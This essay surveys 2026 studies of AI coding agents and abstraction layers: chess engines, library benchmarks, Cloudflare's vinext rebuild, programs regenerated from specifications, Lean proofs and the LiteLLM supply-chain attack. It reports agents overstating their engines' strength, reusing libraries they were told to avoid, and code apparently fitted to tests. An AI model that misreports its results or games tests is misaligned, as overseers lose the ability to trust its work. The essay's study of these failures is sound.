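Acher and Jézéquel don't claim that the languages caused the differences. They list six other influences they couldn't separate: how well the model knows the language, luck within a session, the computer and compiler, the budget, the way each agent measured strength, and the features a language makes practical. The two Java engines that agents built from scratch were almost 600 points apart, more than the gap between most pairs of languages in the table.

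Most agents in the study rated their own engines 200 to 1,100 points too high, because they played too few games at settings that didn't match real play. They also used these ratings to decide which changes to keep. In one session, work on a C engine stopped after four prompts because the agent reported a rating of at least 1,670, when the engine was at about 1,400. Acher and Jézéquel later restarted work on the other C engine with the same language and model, but with properly rated opponents. Its rating rose from 1,415 to 1,798 for about $30. In this single run, better testing raised the rating as much as switching languages would have in many cases.

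Agents also brought back layers that they were supposed to do without. Early drafts of an engine meant to work in CSS, a language for styling web pages, used an existing Python library to play the chess and CSS only to draw the board. A Rust engine took its board and legal moves from a ready-made chess library. Many Rust programmers would start that way, but the engine was meant to be built from scratch. Acher had the Rust engine redone without the library, and the new one was stronger, at 1,989 against 1,723. The improvement can't be credited to removing the layer alone, because the new engine also came from a different agent, took 55 prompts instead of 3, and cost five times as much.

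### The same programs with and without a library

*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better controlled comparison. Its benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, has 242 small programming problems based on 15 established human-written libraries in four programming languages. The libraries include pandas, a Python library that handles tables of data, and clap, a Rust library that reads the options a user types after a command. Each problem can be solved with or without a library. Three fairly cheap AI models wrote every program under several conditions: with the human-written library, with no library for that purpose, and with libraries that stronger models had designed. The agents worked offline, and automatic checks stopped them from using a human-written library where they weren't supposed to.

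Each program gets a score of

q² × ρ

where *q* is the fraction of tests that it passes and *ρ* is its simplicity. To work out *ρ*, the researchers take a reference program that experts wrote with the human-written library, and divide the reference's size by the new program's size, counting anything above 1 as 1. They do this for four measures (lines of code, the number of branches, how deeply the branches nest, and the quantity of names and operators) and average the results. A program that passes 80% of the tests and is as simple as the reference scores 0.8² × 1 = 0.64. One that passes all of them but is one and a half times as large on every measure scores 1² × 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Squaring *q* therefore puts the longer program that works slightly ahead. The published scores are averages, multiplied by 100.

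| Condition | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.10 |
| Human-written library | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.24 |
| Best agent-designed library (Opus 5.5) | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.17 |
| Weakest agent-designed library (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.18 |

The human-written libraries add 12.3 points to the score before rounding, all of them from simplicity. Test-pass rates ranged only from 84.1% to 86.6% across all conditions. Agents with no library reached 86.4% and spent less than half as much per program as agents with the human-written library. On three of the 15 tasks, agents with no library scored better even with simplicity included.

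The instructions account for part of the difference in both score and cost. Agents with a library were told to read its documentation, match each requirement to something in it, and question every line they wrote by hand. Orlanski and colleagues also ran one of the three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, without these detailed instructions and simply asked it to use the human-written library and write little code. Its score fell from 45.5 to 37.0, not far above the 33.3 it got with no library, and its cost per program fell from 15 cents to 8. In about a quarter of these attempts it never opened the library's files, though nearly all of those programs still used the library from memory. A model can use pandas from memory, but not the kettle shop's private payment library.

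### What a simpler program is worth

Based on these figures, someone who cared only about working programs and the agent's bill would leave the library out. The advantage of keeping it is that each program contains less code of its own, so reviewers have less to read and whoever changes the program later should have less to break. Most of that advantage disappears if nobody reads the code and an agent generates a new program from the specification whenever the requirements change.

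The scoring also favours the library somewhat. It compares each program with one that experts wrote using the human-written library, so a program without the library gets full marks for simplicity only if its handwritten code is as short as a few library calls. The code inside the library isn't counted. That is fair when an outside team maintains the library, but the kettle shop maintains its own payment library and should count that code too. The researchers also chose problems where a library saves a lot of code, which is sensible for comparing libraries but makes 12.3 points a poor estimate of what an average layer is worth.

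The benchmark uses measures of simplicity that software engineers have long treated as proxies for how hard a program is to maintain, mostly with human maintainers in mind. It doesn't measure that difficulty directly, and the evidence is mixed on whether simpler programs are also easier for agents to change.

### Handing the code to the next agent

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful experiment on this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They took 1,377 tasks from existing benchmarks, mostly bugs to fix and features to add in real projects. In each project, they deleted the bodies of the functions relevant to the task, kept the names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite the bodies. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for the project's existing behavior. The same AI model then attempted the original task once with the human code and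 once with the agent's code.

Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% of tasks solved to 32.0%. The average drop was about 4 points for fixing bugs and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In 454 cases, agents succeeded with only one of the two versions, which was the human version 64% of the time and the agent version 36% of the time.

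Both versions had the same interface and passed the same tests, so the problem must have come from behaviour that neither the interface nor the tests specified. Patel and colleagues found that the usual measures of complexity mostly didn't predict which tasks would fail. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. At the kettle shop, an agent might rewrite a function so that it returns an empty result for an unknown card instead of raising an error. Every test would still pass, but months later a new feature that relies on the error would fail to charge customers.

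The experiment's design may explain part of the gap. The tests for the second task came from projects that contained the human code, so a version that behaved differently in a reasonable way could still fail them. The models, which included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, were also fairly old by the time the study appeared in June 2026. Newer models may be better at writing such code, working with it, or both.

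The agents in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* started with a structure that people had designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build on their own designs instead. The benchmark has 36 problems that grow in three to eight steps, for a total of 196 steps. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python source code, then adds other programming languages in later steps, so an agent that has tied everything to Python has to undo a lot of work. The instructions describe only the program's external behavior. The agent never sees the tests, and it carries nothing from one step to the next except its code.

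None of the 15 models finished a problem with every test passing at every step. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. A later leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, shows little change, with GPT-6 Astra at 16.3% and Opus 5.5 at 14.3%. This standard is very strict because tests from earlier steps still apply, so one early mistake can spoil every later step, whereas Simon's watchmaker could count on each finished assembly staying sound. Opus 5.5 passed the tests of the main functions at 74% of the steps.

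The code's complexity also became more concentrated. Orlanski and colleagues define erosion as the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-written Python projects, and averaged 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for people. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. It handled seven command options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the agent never moved the repeated code into its own function, which would have been about the smallest useful layer. However, the human projects are different programs and no people attempted the benchmark, so the comparison shows only that the agents' code scored worse on these measures.

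It is less clear that the untidiness hurt the agents. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Similar instructions made the other models' code tidier at the start but in most cases did not slow its decay. If agents needed tidy code as much as people do, the tidier runs should have done better as the programs grew. This isn't decisive, because the instructions may have distracted the agents. There is also some evidence that untidy code makes agents do more work. In a 2026 experiment by Trivedi and Schmitt, cited in the LibraryDesignBench paper, agents used more text and went back to more files when the code was more tangled and broke more style rules.

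A result from one agent may not hold for another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares the code that five agents contributed to real projects. The typical change from Claude Code had branches nested four levels deep, compared with three for the others, and the typical change from Codex contained no comments. Most of these differences were small, but they are a reason to test with the agent the team will use.

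Together, these studies leave the value of a simpler program uncertain. Researchers could settle much of this question by asking fresh agents to change the LibraryDesignBench programs that earlier agents wrote with and without the human-written library.

### Do agents rediscover layers or remember them?

When agents are free to choose a design, they mostly choose layers that a human engineer would recognise. The best-known example is the Claude C Compiler. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described the project on 5 February 2026, when the company's Opus 4.6 model was new. Sixteen copies of Claude worked in parallel and produced a compiler that could build a bootable version of the Linux operating system.

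Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, the toolkit behind many modern compilers, then reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found that the first major batch of changes had already laid out the classic structure of a compiler, which turns text into a tree, the tree into an intermediate form, and that form into machine code. Some instruction names would even be familiar to LLVM developers. He called it "a competent textbook implementation" and real progress, but saw nothing novel in it.

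Lattner was more critical of how the layers were implemented. Several choices seemed to him designed to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and he expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite. Its list of reported bugs seemed to confirm this. So the compiler had the usual layers, but some of them worked less generally than an engineer would expect from their names. He was judging a single project and the models available in February.

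LibraryDesignBench shows the same tendency to reuse known designs on a larger scale. It gave the models a list of requirements for each library and two or three examples of its use, and left the rest of the design to them. On 11 of the 15 tasks, they reproduced the abstractions of the human-written library. For instance, when asked for a Rust library to read command-line options, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 used `Command::new` followed by a chain of `.arg` calls, as in clap.

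AI agents don't have human memory limits, but they learned to program from human code, so their arriving at the same abstractions may not show that the abstractions are right. Lattner thinks that Claude in effect translated large parts of LLVM and another compiler, GCC, into Rust, and he describes such models as "extraordinarily powerful distribution followers". Acher and Jézéquel compared how 26 of the chess engines avoid judging a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces. All followed the same basic steps, and 19 used the phrase "stand pat" for one of those steps, as the chess programmers' wiki does. But their code was rarely similar, and no engine was a recognisable copy. The agents seem to have learned the abstraction from people and written new code for it in each language.

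The Rust libraries suggest that AI sometimes copies a design it remembers instead of choosing a more useful one. The real clap has a shorter way to declare options, and the experts used it in their reference programs. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 copied the longer way, though the score rewards short programs. They may have avoided the shorter way because it is harder to build. Thompson's evolved circuit, by contrast, came from a search that had no human designs to draw on, and it had none of the usual layers.

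Orlanski and colleagues also tried to steer one designer, GPT-6 Astra, away from human habits. They told it that people didn't need to understand the library at all, that it should prefer "big flat surfaces over layers", and that it should write its users' programs first and then try the library out on other agents. The libraries it designed shared fewer names with the human-written ones, 13.4% against 19.4%, and single calls that did the whole task replaced long chains of calls. The average score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, almost level with the human-written libraries, while the cost of designing a library nearly doubled to about $8. Because all the advice was tested at once, nobody knows which part helped, but the gain does show that GPT-6 Astra's default design wasn't the best it could make for other agents. The instructions still required a library, so the experiment tests how the layer's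 shape matters and leaves open whether there should be one.

Imitation can be useful in an interface. When GPT-5.6 Luna searched a library, it mostly looked for function names it expected to find. A library that uses familiar names is therefore easier for such an agent to use. The familiar abstraction serves as a shared convention among models trained on the same texts. That is a reason to keep it for now, but a weaker one than if every capable builder would have to invent it.

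So the fact that agents converge on human designs is poor evidence about whether AI needs those designs. The scores are better evidence, and they were only modestly higher with a good library. Opus 5.5's libraries scored 2.3 points higher than the human-written ones and cost about $9.60 each to make. Agents spent about 7 cents less per program with them than with the human-written libraries, so each library would recover its design cost after roughly 145 programs. Compared with using no library, it would never recover that cost in money alone.

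### Libraries that agents don't use

Researchers have been trying for several years to get AI systems to build their own libraries. In earlier systems such as ReGAL and LATM, both from 2024, one model turned solved tasks into small reusable functions and passed them to another. LibraryDesignBench is harder because the designer has to work from a general description to foresee what other agents will need. Opus 5.5's results show that this can work, but the other results are less encouraging.

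A poor library can be worse than none. Programs that used DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries scored about 9% lower than programs with no library. In the functional language Haskell, agent-designed libraries scored lower than no library in about 70% of designer-task pairings. Even Opus 5.5's libraries scored 3.2 points lower than no library on the three tasks where the human-written ones didn't help either.

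The libraries usually caused trouble by being hard to use rather than by lacking features. Orlanski and colleagues had a model examine 810 programs that failed at least one test and were longer than the reference. The model attributed 64% of the excess code to libraries that were rigid or awkward to use, and only 14% to missing features. No person checked those judgements, but a separate analysis of 180 programs, in which people labelled the lines, points in a similar direction. It found that 41% of the code that agents had rebuilt for themselves duplicated features that the library already had but that were hidden or broken. In a typical case, an operation always sorts its results one way and has no setting to change it, so an agent that needs another order rewrites the whole operation.

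Agents cause some of the waste by missing useful parts of a library, whether the library is good or bad. One task involved tantivy, a human-written library for searching text. An agent on its lowest effort setting looked for a stemmer, the part that treats "run" and "running" as the same word. It cut off its search results after the first hundred lines, missed the relevant line, and concluded that the library had no stemmer. Its program scored zero. In all six attempts at higher effort, agents found the stemmer and their programs scored between 79 and 96.

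If the agent at the kettle shop keeps writing payment requests by hand, the shop may still need its payment library. The agent may never have looked inside the library, or may have found that it does almost what the task requires but can't be adjusted. Before deleting the library, the shop could tell the agent to read the documentation and then repeat the same task. If the agent still writes requests by hand, its reasons for each one would show whether the library needs a new setting or the shop can do without it.

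## Finding a check that does not depend on the layer

Suppose the kettle shop does delete its payment library. It would also lose many of the tests that checked its charges, because they call the library's functions. The shop would still have its bank statements, which show what each customer paid regardless of which code took the payment, but it would learn of a mistake only after making it. Sul and Ré's condition for removing any layer is that an oracle must survive the removal.

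### Two programs for graphics chips

Sul and Ré base the condition on their own work with megakernels. A graphics chip usually runs an AI model as a series of short programs called kernels. One might multiply two tables of numbers, and the next might add up the results. Parts of the chip sit idle each time one kernel ends and another begins. A megakernel avoids these pauses by merging the series into one program, but the programmer has to coordinate the chip's hundred or so processors. If one processor reads a number before another has finished writing it, the answer is wrong (a race condition). If two processors wait for each other, the program hangs (a deadlock).

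In 2025 Sul and Ré set out to write megakernels for the Llama models. They could not keep all the details in their heads, so they built a layer of C++ templates to organise the work, but they still spent a couple of months on race conditions and deadlocks. In 2026 they wrote a megakernel for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to only a few of its many sub-networks. This time they deleted the layer, and AI agents wrote code directly for the target chip.

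Sul and Ré moved some of the old layer into the prompt. They could describe its ideas to the agents in an "incomplete, messy form" instead of designing templates for them. The ideas mattered as much as before, and no agent could produce a megakernel from a single request.

They also kept their checks. They had reference implementations, which are simpler programs that compute the same thing, and numerical tolerances, which set how large a difference in results can be attributed to rounding. Someone has to choose these tolerances because a chip rounds its numbers, so adding them in a different order changes the last digits. They also knew roughly what the timing chart of a good megakernel looks like, with few gaps where processors are idle. A new team could get the reference programs and tolerances from files and run those checks unattended, but it would lack the feel for a good chart that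 people develop over months of working on such programs.

Sul and Ré admit three limits to their argument. First, a shared layer gives people a common place to review and reuse work, so separate teams don't each have to check everything again. Second, there is no shared oracle. Somebody has to write the tests for a megakernel, and something has to check those tests. Sul and Ré would keep the layer in fields where nobody knows what a right answer looks like. Third, they call themselves a "single, biased sample" because they removed layers in a field they knew deeply. Newcomers also learn from layers, and Sul and Ré can't tell whether an agent would fill the gaps as well for someone new to these chips.

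The case is good evidence that experts with a strong oracle could do without the layer. It doesn't show how much they gained, because the two megakernels ran different models, and Sul and Ré don't report how long the second one took or how fast it ran.

### Rebuilding Next.js

Cloudflare's project involved a much larger program and many more tests. The hosting company Vercel maintains the Next.js framework, whose output suits Vercel's servers. Other hosts, including Cloudflare, had therefore relied on a converter called OpenNext, which new versions of Next.js kept breaking. Faulkner decided to write a new implementation of the Next.js interface on top of Vite, the build tool that most other web frameworks use. He called it vinext.

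Faulkner, an engineering manager, spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, and the first code went in on 13 February 2026. By that evening vinext could produce basic pages. By the next afternoon it could display 10 of the 11 pages in a Next.js demonstration app, and by the third day it could put working apps on Cloudflare's servers. Faulkner would define a task and let the AI write the code and its tests. He merged the result if the tests passed and gave the AI the error messages if they failed. Other agents reviewed the changes. The project took over 800 sessions and cost about $1,100 in AI usage.

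At launch, vinext had more than 1,700 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 380 end-to-end tests, which operate a whole site through a browser. Some of these tests came directly from the Next.js test suite. The new framework covered 94% of the Next.js interface.

Faulkner lists four conditions that all had to hold at once:

- The interface had extensive documentation, and the model already knew it from training.
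- Next.js had thousands of tests that Cloudflare could borrow.
- Vite already did the hard work of turning source files into a finished site.
- The newest models could keep a program of this size coherent.

Only the last of these is about AI. People had built and maintained the others for years, and two of them are layers or parts of layers. A developer who switches to vinext changes one word in a project's scripts and keeps writing the same code to the same interface. So the project replaced Vercel's implementation and made a converter unnecessary for many sites, but the framework layer is still there. Faulkner's conclusion that AI needed "no intermediate framework" is about how the AI worked between the interface and Vite. The code it wrote there is itself a framework. It has about 67,000 lines, compared with 194,000 in the core of Next.js, according to Gergely's count in *The Pulse*, a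 software engineering newsletter.

Gergely estimated that AI had made the job at least 100 times faster, at a time when developers reported an average gain of about 10% from AI tools. He thinks the likely reason is that tests could verify the result here, while most work is more open-ended. If so, the same AI is far more useful where good tests already exist. Software owners may respond by keeping their tests private. SQLite, a widely used database, already does this with its most comprehensive test suite and sells access to it. The drawing tool tldraw announced that it would hide its tests too, but this turned out to be a joke. Vinext has to keep up with new versions of Next.js, so its tests will stay current only if Vercel keeps publishing them or Cloudflare writes its own.

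### What the tests left out

Faulkner's announcement said customers were running vinext in production, but further down it called the project experimental. Gergely pointed out that the customer named in the announcement was running a beta site.

Security researchers began examining the code at once. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal describe running their company's AI tool on it overnight. The tool returned 45 findings, of which they validated 24 by hand and rated four as critical. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, posting as rauchg, announced seven confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Pedhapati and Jaiswal sell security services and Rauch runs a rival host, so all three had a commercial interest in the findings, but the researchers published working attacks and Cloudflare fixed the faults.

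The worst fault was in how vinext stored visitors' data. A website handles many requests at once, and each needs its own storage for details such as the visitor's session cookie. On Cloudflare's servers, vinext's method for creating that storage didn't work, so all requests shared the same storage. When two requests overlapped, one visitor could receive another's cookie and gain access to their account. Every test had passed because the tests sent one request at a time. A test can miss a megakernel's race conditions for a similar reason, because the program may give the right answer when the timing doesn't trigger them.

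Another fault shows more directly what can be lost when an implementation is replaced. Suppose the kettle shop's site fetches a customer's saved address and keeps a copy for a minute. Vinext labelled the copy with the web address requested but not with the customer who requested it, so the next customer would see the first one's details. In Next.js, a request that carries login details doesn't use the shared copy. Pedhapati and Jaiswal didn't find this rule in the documentation or the tests, and say it came from incidents on live sites. The rule existed only in the old code, which was the part Cloudflare replaced.

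Some faults came from how parts interacted, even though each part worked properly on its own. For example, a site can run a login check before it shows any page whose address starts with `/admin`. Next.js decodes a web address once and passes the same result to every later stage. Vinext decoded it twice, once before the login check and once after, so a request for `/%2561dmin` reached the check as `/%61dmin`, passed, and then became `/admin`. Testing each stage separately would not have caught this.

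Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, gave a different account of what went wrong in Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*. He said that the agents had repeated vulnerabilities Next.js once had, and that they found and fixed these immediately when someone pointed them to the public record of past flaws. Adding that record to an oracle takes little work, and anyone who replaces a layer should probably start with it. But it would not contain a rule that engineers had added quietly after an incident.

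The original was not a reliable standard either. By 17 November, Next.js (2026) had issued 51 security advisories for the year, up from 14 in 2025 and 6 in 2024. Seventy per cent of the flaws were in code at least a year old, and the team says this is because AI has made old flaws much easier to find. So years of heavy use had added some hard-won rules to the code but left many mistakes in it. The team also traced some flaws to mismatches between Next.js and the systems that host it. Its remedy is a formal contract with hosting companies, which adds an interface where Cloudflare had been struggling with a converter.

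Vinext did become a finished product. *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* noted that the first beta came some 20 weeks after the announcement of a one-week rebuild. Cloudflare then recommended vinext as the default way to run Next.js on its servers, though it still called it a beta. On 28 September, Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) presented version 1.0 as ready for production, with an automated testing pipeline. The AI had covered 94% of the interface within a week, but Cloudflare needed about seven more months before it called the result ready for production.

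### Keeping the specification and regenerating the program

If documentation and tests can leave out something important, people can try to write more of it down. Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, proposes that people maintain only a specification, S = (R, C, I, T, O), and that an agent generate the executable program from it. The five parts are easiest to see in Di Santi's own example, a program that prices orders:

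| Part | Meaning | In the pricing program |
|---|---|---|
| R | Requirements | Work out the subtotal, a volume discount and sales tax |
| C | Contracts, which must hold for every input | Subtotal − discount + tax equals the total exactly |
| I | Interfaces | The format of an order and of the reply |
| T | Tests | Worked examples and randomly generated orders |
| O | Operational objectives | Price 99% of orders in under a millisecond |

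A generator G turns S into an executable artifact A, and an external validation process V decides whether to accept it. The condition for using the program is

V(A, S) = PASS

When a requirement changes, people edit S and the agent generates a new A, which may look nothing like the old one. Nobody patches the program, so untidy code no longer matters. Di Santi expects "specification debt" to become the problem instead, as specifications accumulate contradictions and outdated assumptions.

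To test the scheme, Di Santi had GPT-5.6 Luna write ten pricing programs and ten authorization programs, which decide who may read or change which documents. The model wrote each program from the specification alone, without seeing earlier ones. It used LLVM IR, the intermediate form that some compilers produce on the way to machine code. Each pricing program ran on 1,013 test cases and each authorization program on 1,020, including 1,000 random cases in each domain. All 20 programs passed every case.

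A program can satisfy the contract in the table and still charge the wrong amount. Under Di Santi's rules, an order of 40 kettles at 30 euros each has a subtotal of 1,200 euros and gets a 5% discount of 60 euros. German tax at 19% on the remaining 1,140 euros is 216.60, so the total is 1,356.60. If a faulty program gives a 10% discount instead, it takes off 120 euros, adds 205.20 in tax and charges 1,285.20. The contract still holds, because 1,200 − 120 + 205.20 is 1,285.20. Checking thousands of random orders against that contract alone would never expose the mistake. Somebody has to supply the right discount, through either a worked example or a second program that calculates it independently.

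The experiment shows that an agent can regenerate a small program repeatedly without changing its tested behaviour, but it doesn't yet show how reliably. With ten successes out of ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Di Santi partly acknowledges this by calling the bound loose. Running each program on a thousand cases doesn't tighten the bound much, because those cases provide little evidence about the next program the agent will write. Di Santi also did not systematically measure speed or the other operational objectives, so the experiment tested only part of V.

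The programs were tiny and stored no data. A new version of the kettle shop's software would have to read last year's orders, including any odd choices an earlier version made when saving them. Di Santi calls the loss of such choices "regeneration amnesia" and treats it as an open problem. The stored data in effect become part of the specification, even if no one has documented them.

LLVM IR is also an abstraction layer. It hides the processor's registers, and an ordinary compiler still had to translate it into machine code. The instructions for the authorization programs also allowed calls to the standard C library for reading input and comparing text. So the experiment removed readable source code but kept most of the layers beneath it. In an earlier test, Di Santi found that an LLVM program ran about 74 times as fast as a Python one, but said the result was not conclusive. Programs in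 conventional compiled languages also tend to run far faster than Python programs, so skipping source code may explain little of the gain.

### Who checks the check

Di Santi argues that a model must not grade its own work, since it may repeat its programming errors when grading. Under the "asymmetric oracle principle", validation has to rest on running the program and comparing results, not on a model's opinion. This is sensible but may not be enough, because a model can also write the tests. The prompt record for the pricing experiment includes instructions for a model to generate the worked examples, the random tests and the program that runs them. Such tests run the same way every time, but a model that misreads a rounding rule can put the same mistake into both the program and its tests. The authorization programs had a better safeguard, a reference program written independently of them.

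The specification also had gaps. According to a warning in one prompt, it didn't state whether capital letters matter in the name of a tax jurisdiction, so a program could either accept "eu-de" as Germany or reject it. The authorization specification required at least 14 worked and boundary cases, but the reported results list 12. The random requests may well have included the other two. The scheme doesn't automatically compare the specification with the results, so a reader has to do so to find the mismatch.

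Vinext's AI also wrote code and tests together, although the tests from Next.js provided some outside check. Agents can make large errors when they judge their own work. Most of the chess-playing agents overrated their own engines, and Lattner suspected that parts of the Claude C Compiler were fitted to the tests. A different agent with the opposite goal can do better. Vercel now has one attack every proposed change to Next.js, and it has caught problems in changes that had already passed human review and all the automatic tests. Anyone can run a successful attack to confirm that it works, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's opinion, although a failed attack proves much less.

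A team can also measure an oracle before relying on it. Di Santi lists mutation testing among the checks that future experiments should use. This means breaking a working program in many small ways and counting how many of the breaks make a test fail. The kettle shop could do this while it still has its payment library, for example by making the library charge a card twice, drop the delivery fee, or treat a declined card as paid. If every test of the finished shop still passes after one of these changes, only the library's code prevents that mistake, and the shop needs another test before it deletes the library.

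### Why people trust compilers

For decades, businesses have run programs that nobody read. With GeneXus, a commercial code generator, developers described a company's data, business rules, transactions and reports, and GeneXus produced the program in COBOL, RPG, Java or C#. When the description changed, it also worked out how to convert the existing database. Di Santi, who uses GeneXus as the main precedent, reports that developers did not read the generated code. Other tools did similar work from forms and tables of rules. A 1990 NASA report explored generating code and documentation from structured requirements.

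People trusted these generators partly because they were narrow. They handled only the kinds of program their makers had foreseen, and they applied fixed rules, so the same description always gave the same result. A compiler covers far more kinds of program but also applies fixed rules. Many people use the same compiler, so if it mistranslates a loop, somebody eventually notices. The maintainers can reproduce the fault, correct it and add a test, and the correction then protects every program compiled afterwards.

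An agent that writes each program afresh doesn't build up trust in this way. Its mistake in the kettle shop's tax calculation may never occur again, and correcting it doesn't improve the next shop's program. So even if Sul and Ré are right that agents differ from compilers only in degree, each program an agent writes needs its own check, whereas a compiler's users can rely mostly on the compiler's track record.

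### What a proof checker can settle

The strongest check of this kind is a proof checker such as Lean. Mathematicians write a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a fairly small program called the kernel verifies every step. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however tedious the proof is to read.

Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. In October, Axiom Math followed with a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

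Nobody needs to read those lines to know that the theorem holds. The check was also stricter than the expert reading it replaced. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem and prove it by another route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that this key theorem was true but its proof was wrong.

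Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If a formal version covered only n = 4 by mistake, Lean would accept a valid proof of it, though Fermat had already settled that case. A careful reader could spot the error in a minute. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because its statement depends on definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If somebody defined one family so loosely that it included every simple group, the formal theorem would be true but useless. Even so, checking the definitions takes a specialist much less reading than checking the proof.

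Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. OpenAI had just released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet done those tests systematically. Lean has also had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that can let a checker accept a false proof. The post still rejects the conclusion that checking in Lean means little. Lean's kernel is one shared program, so people can find and repair a fault in it as they would a fault in a compiler.

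A valid proof may also be a poor basis for later work. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but says that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its definitions, but somebody has to judge whether those definitions will suit the people and agents who use them next.

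Programmers can use proof checkers on software too. For vinext, a proof that no visitor can ever receive another visitor's data would have to cover every way in which two requests can overlap, including all the timings that the tests missed. But somebody would first have had to think of that rule and state it precisely. Similarly, a proof could establish that the kettle shop's software never charges twice for one order, but the shop would first have to decide whether two taps on "Pay", three seconds apart, count as one order or two.

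## Counting what shared libraries and services provide besides code

Most programs use only a small part of each library they install. The kettle shop might add a package of several thousand lines just to show 30 as "€30.00" in its app. An agent can write the ten lines needed in less time than a programmer takes to compare packages. *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft* suggests that AI replaces libraries more than it replaces the main body of a program, because a function written for the program is likely to fit better. LibraryDesignBench supports part of this, since agents without a library passed as many tests as agents with one, for less than half the cost.

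It also helps that the next agent to work on the shop's code can read all ten lines. HN Showcase's entry for yoink, a coding tool, credits OpenAI with the argument that agents reason better about rewritten functions they can see in full than about opaque external packages. Nobody outside the shop can change the ten lines, either, and a run of attacks in 2026 made that a much more pressing reason to write them.

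### The attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program call many companies' AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. The attackers had already compromised Trivy, a shared security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran whenever they built a release, and used it to obtain LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

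Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, listed what the malware looked for: login keys, cloud passwords, database histories and nine kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. In one of the two versions, installing the package was enough to start the theft, even if no program used LiteLLM. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, points out that the source code on GitHub stayed clean throughout, so a careful reader of that code would have found nothing. It also explains that LiteLLM was a good target because a library that connects to every AI provider holds the keys to all of them. Mozilla.ai offers a rival library, but its explanation is still valid.

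According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), nobody reported the malware in LiteLLM for 79 minutes, and the poisoned versions stayed up for 2 hours 32 minutes. They were downloaded more than 119,000 times in that period. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same length of time, so PyPI estimated that 40–50% of installs took the newest version, while the rest specified an older one. Many of the downloads probably came from automated systems that reinstall everything several times a day, so the number of victims must be smaller than the number of downloads.

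*Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* reports that Karpathy, an AI researcher, advised developers to have a language model "yoink" simple functions out of a library and into their own code instead of importing the whole library. He had favoured this before the attack. In February, gu-log's *TL;DR* (2026) quoted him as saying "Libraries are over, LLMs are the new compiler" and as recommending small, self-contained pieces of code.

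The yoink tool puts this advice into practice. It finds the functions a program uses, writes tests and checks them against the original library while it is still available, and then has an agent reimplement the functions. It keeps "foundational primitives" as dependencies rather than copying them, however little of them a program uses.

### What copying would have prevented

Once the kettle shop copies a function into its own code, the copy can't receive the library's updates, whether malicious or useful. PyPI recommends lock files and cooldowns for keeping the library while controlling when new code arrives. A lock file records the exact version and checksum of each package, so that a later install fetches the same files or fails. A cooldown tells the installer to ignore anything published in, say, the past three days.

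A three-day cooldown would have been more than long enough in March. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM within three hours and removed telnyx, which was poisoned in the same campaign, in under four. A cooldown also delays urgent fixes, although some update tools exempt security fixes by default. And it relies on other people to find the malware first. Thirteen user reports helped PyPI catch the LiteLLM malware. If every user waited three days, discovery would depend almost entirely on the researchers who scan new releases.

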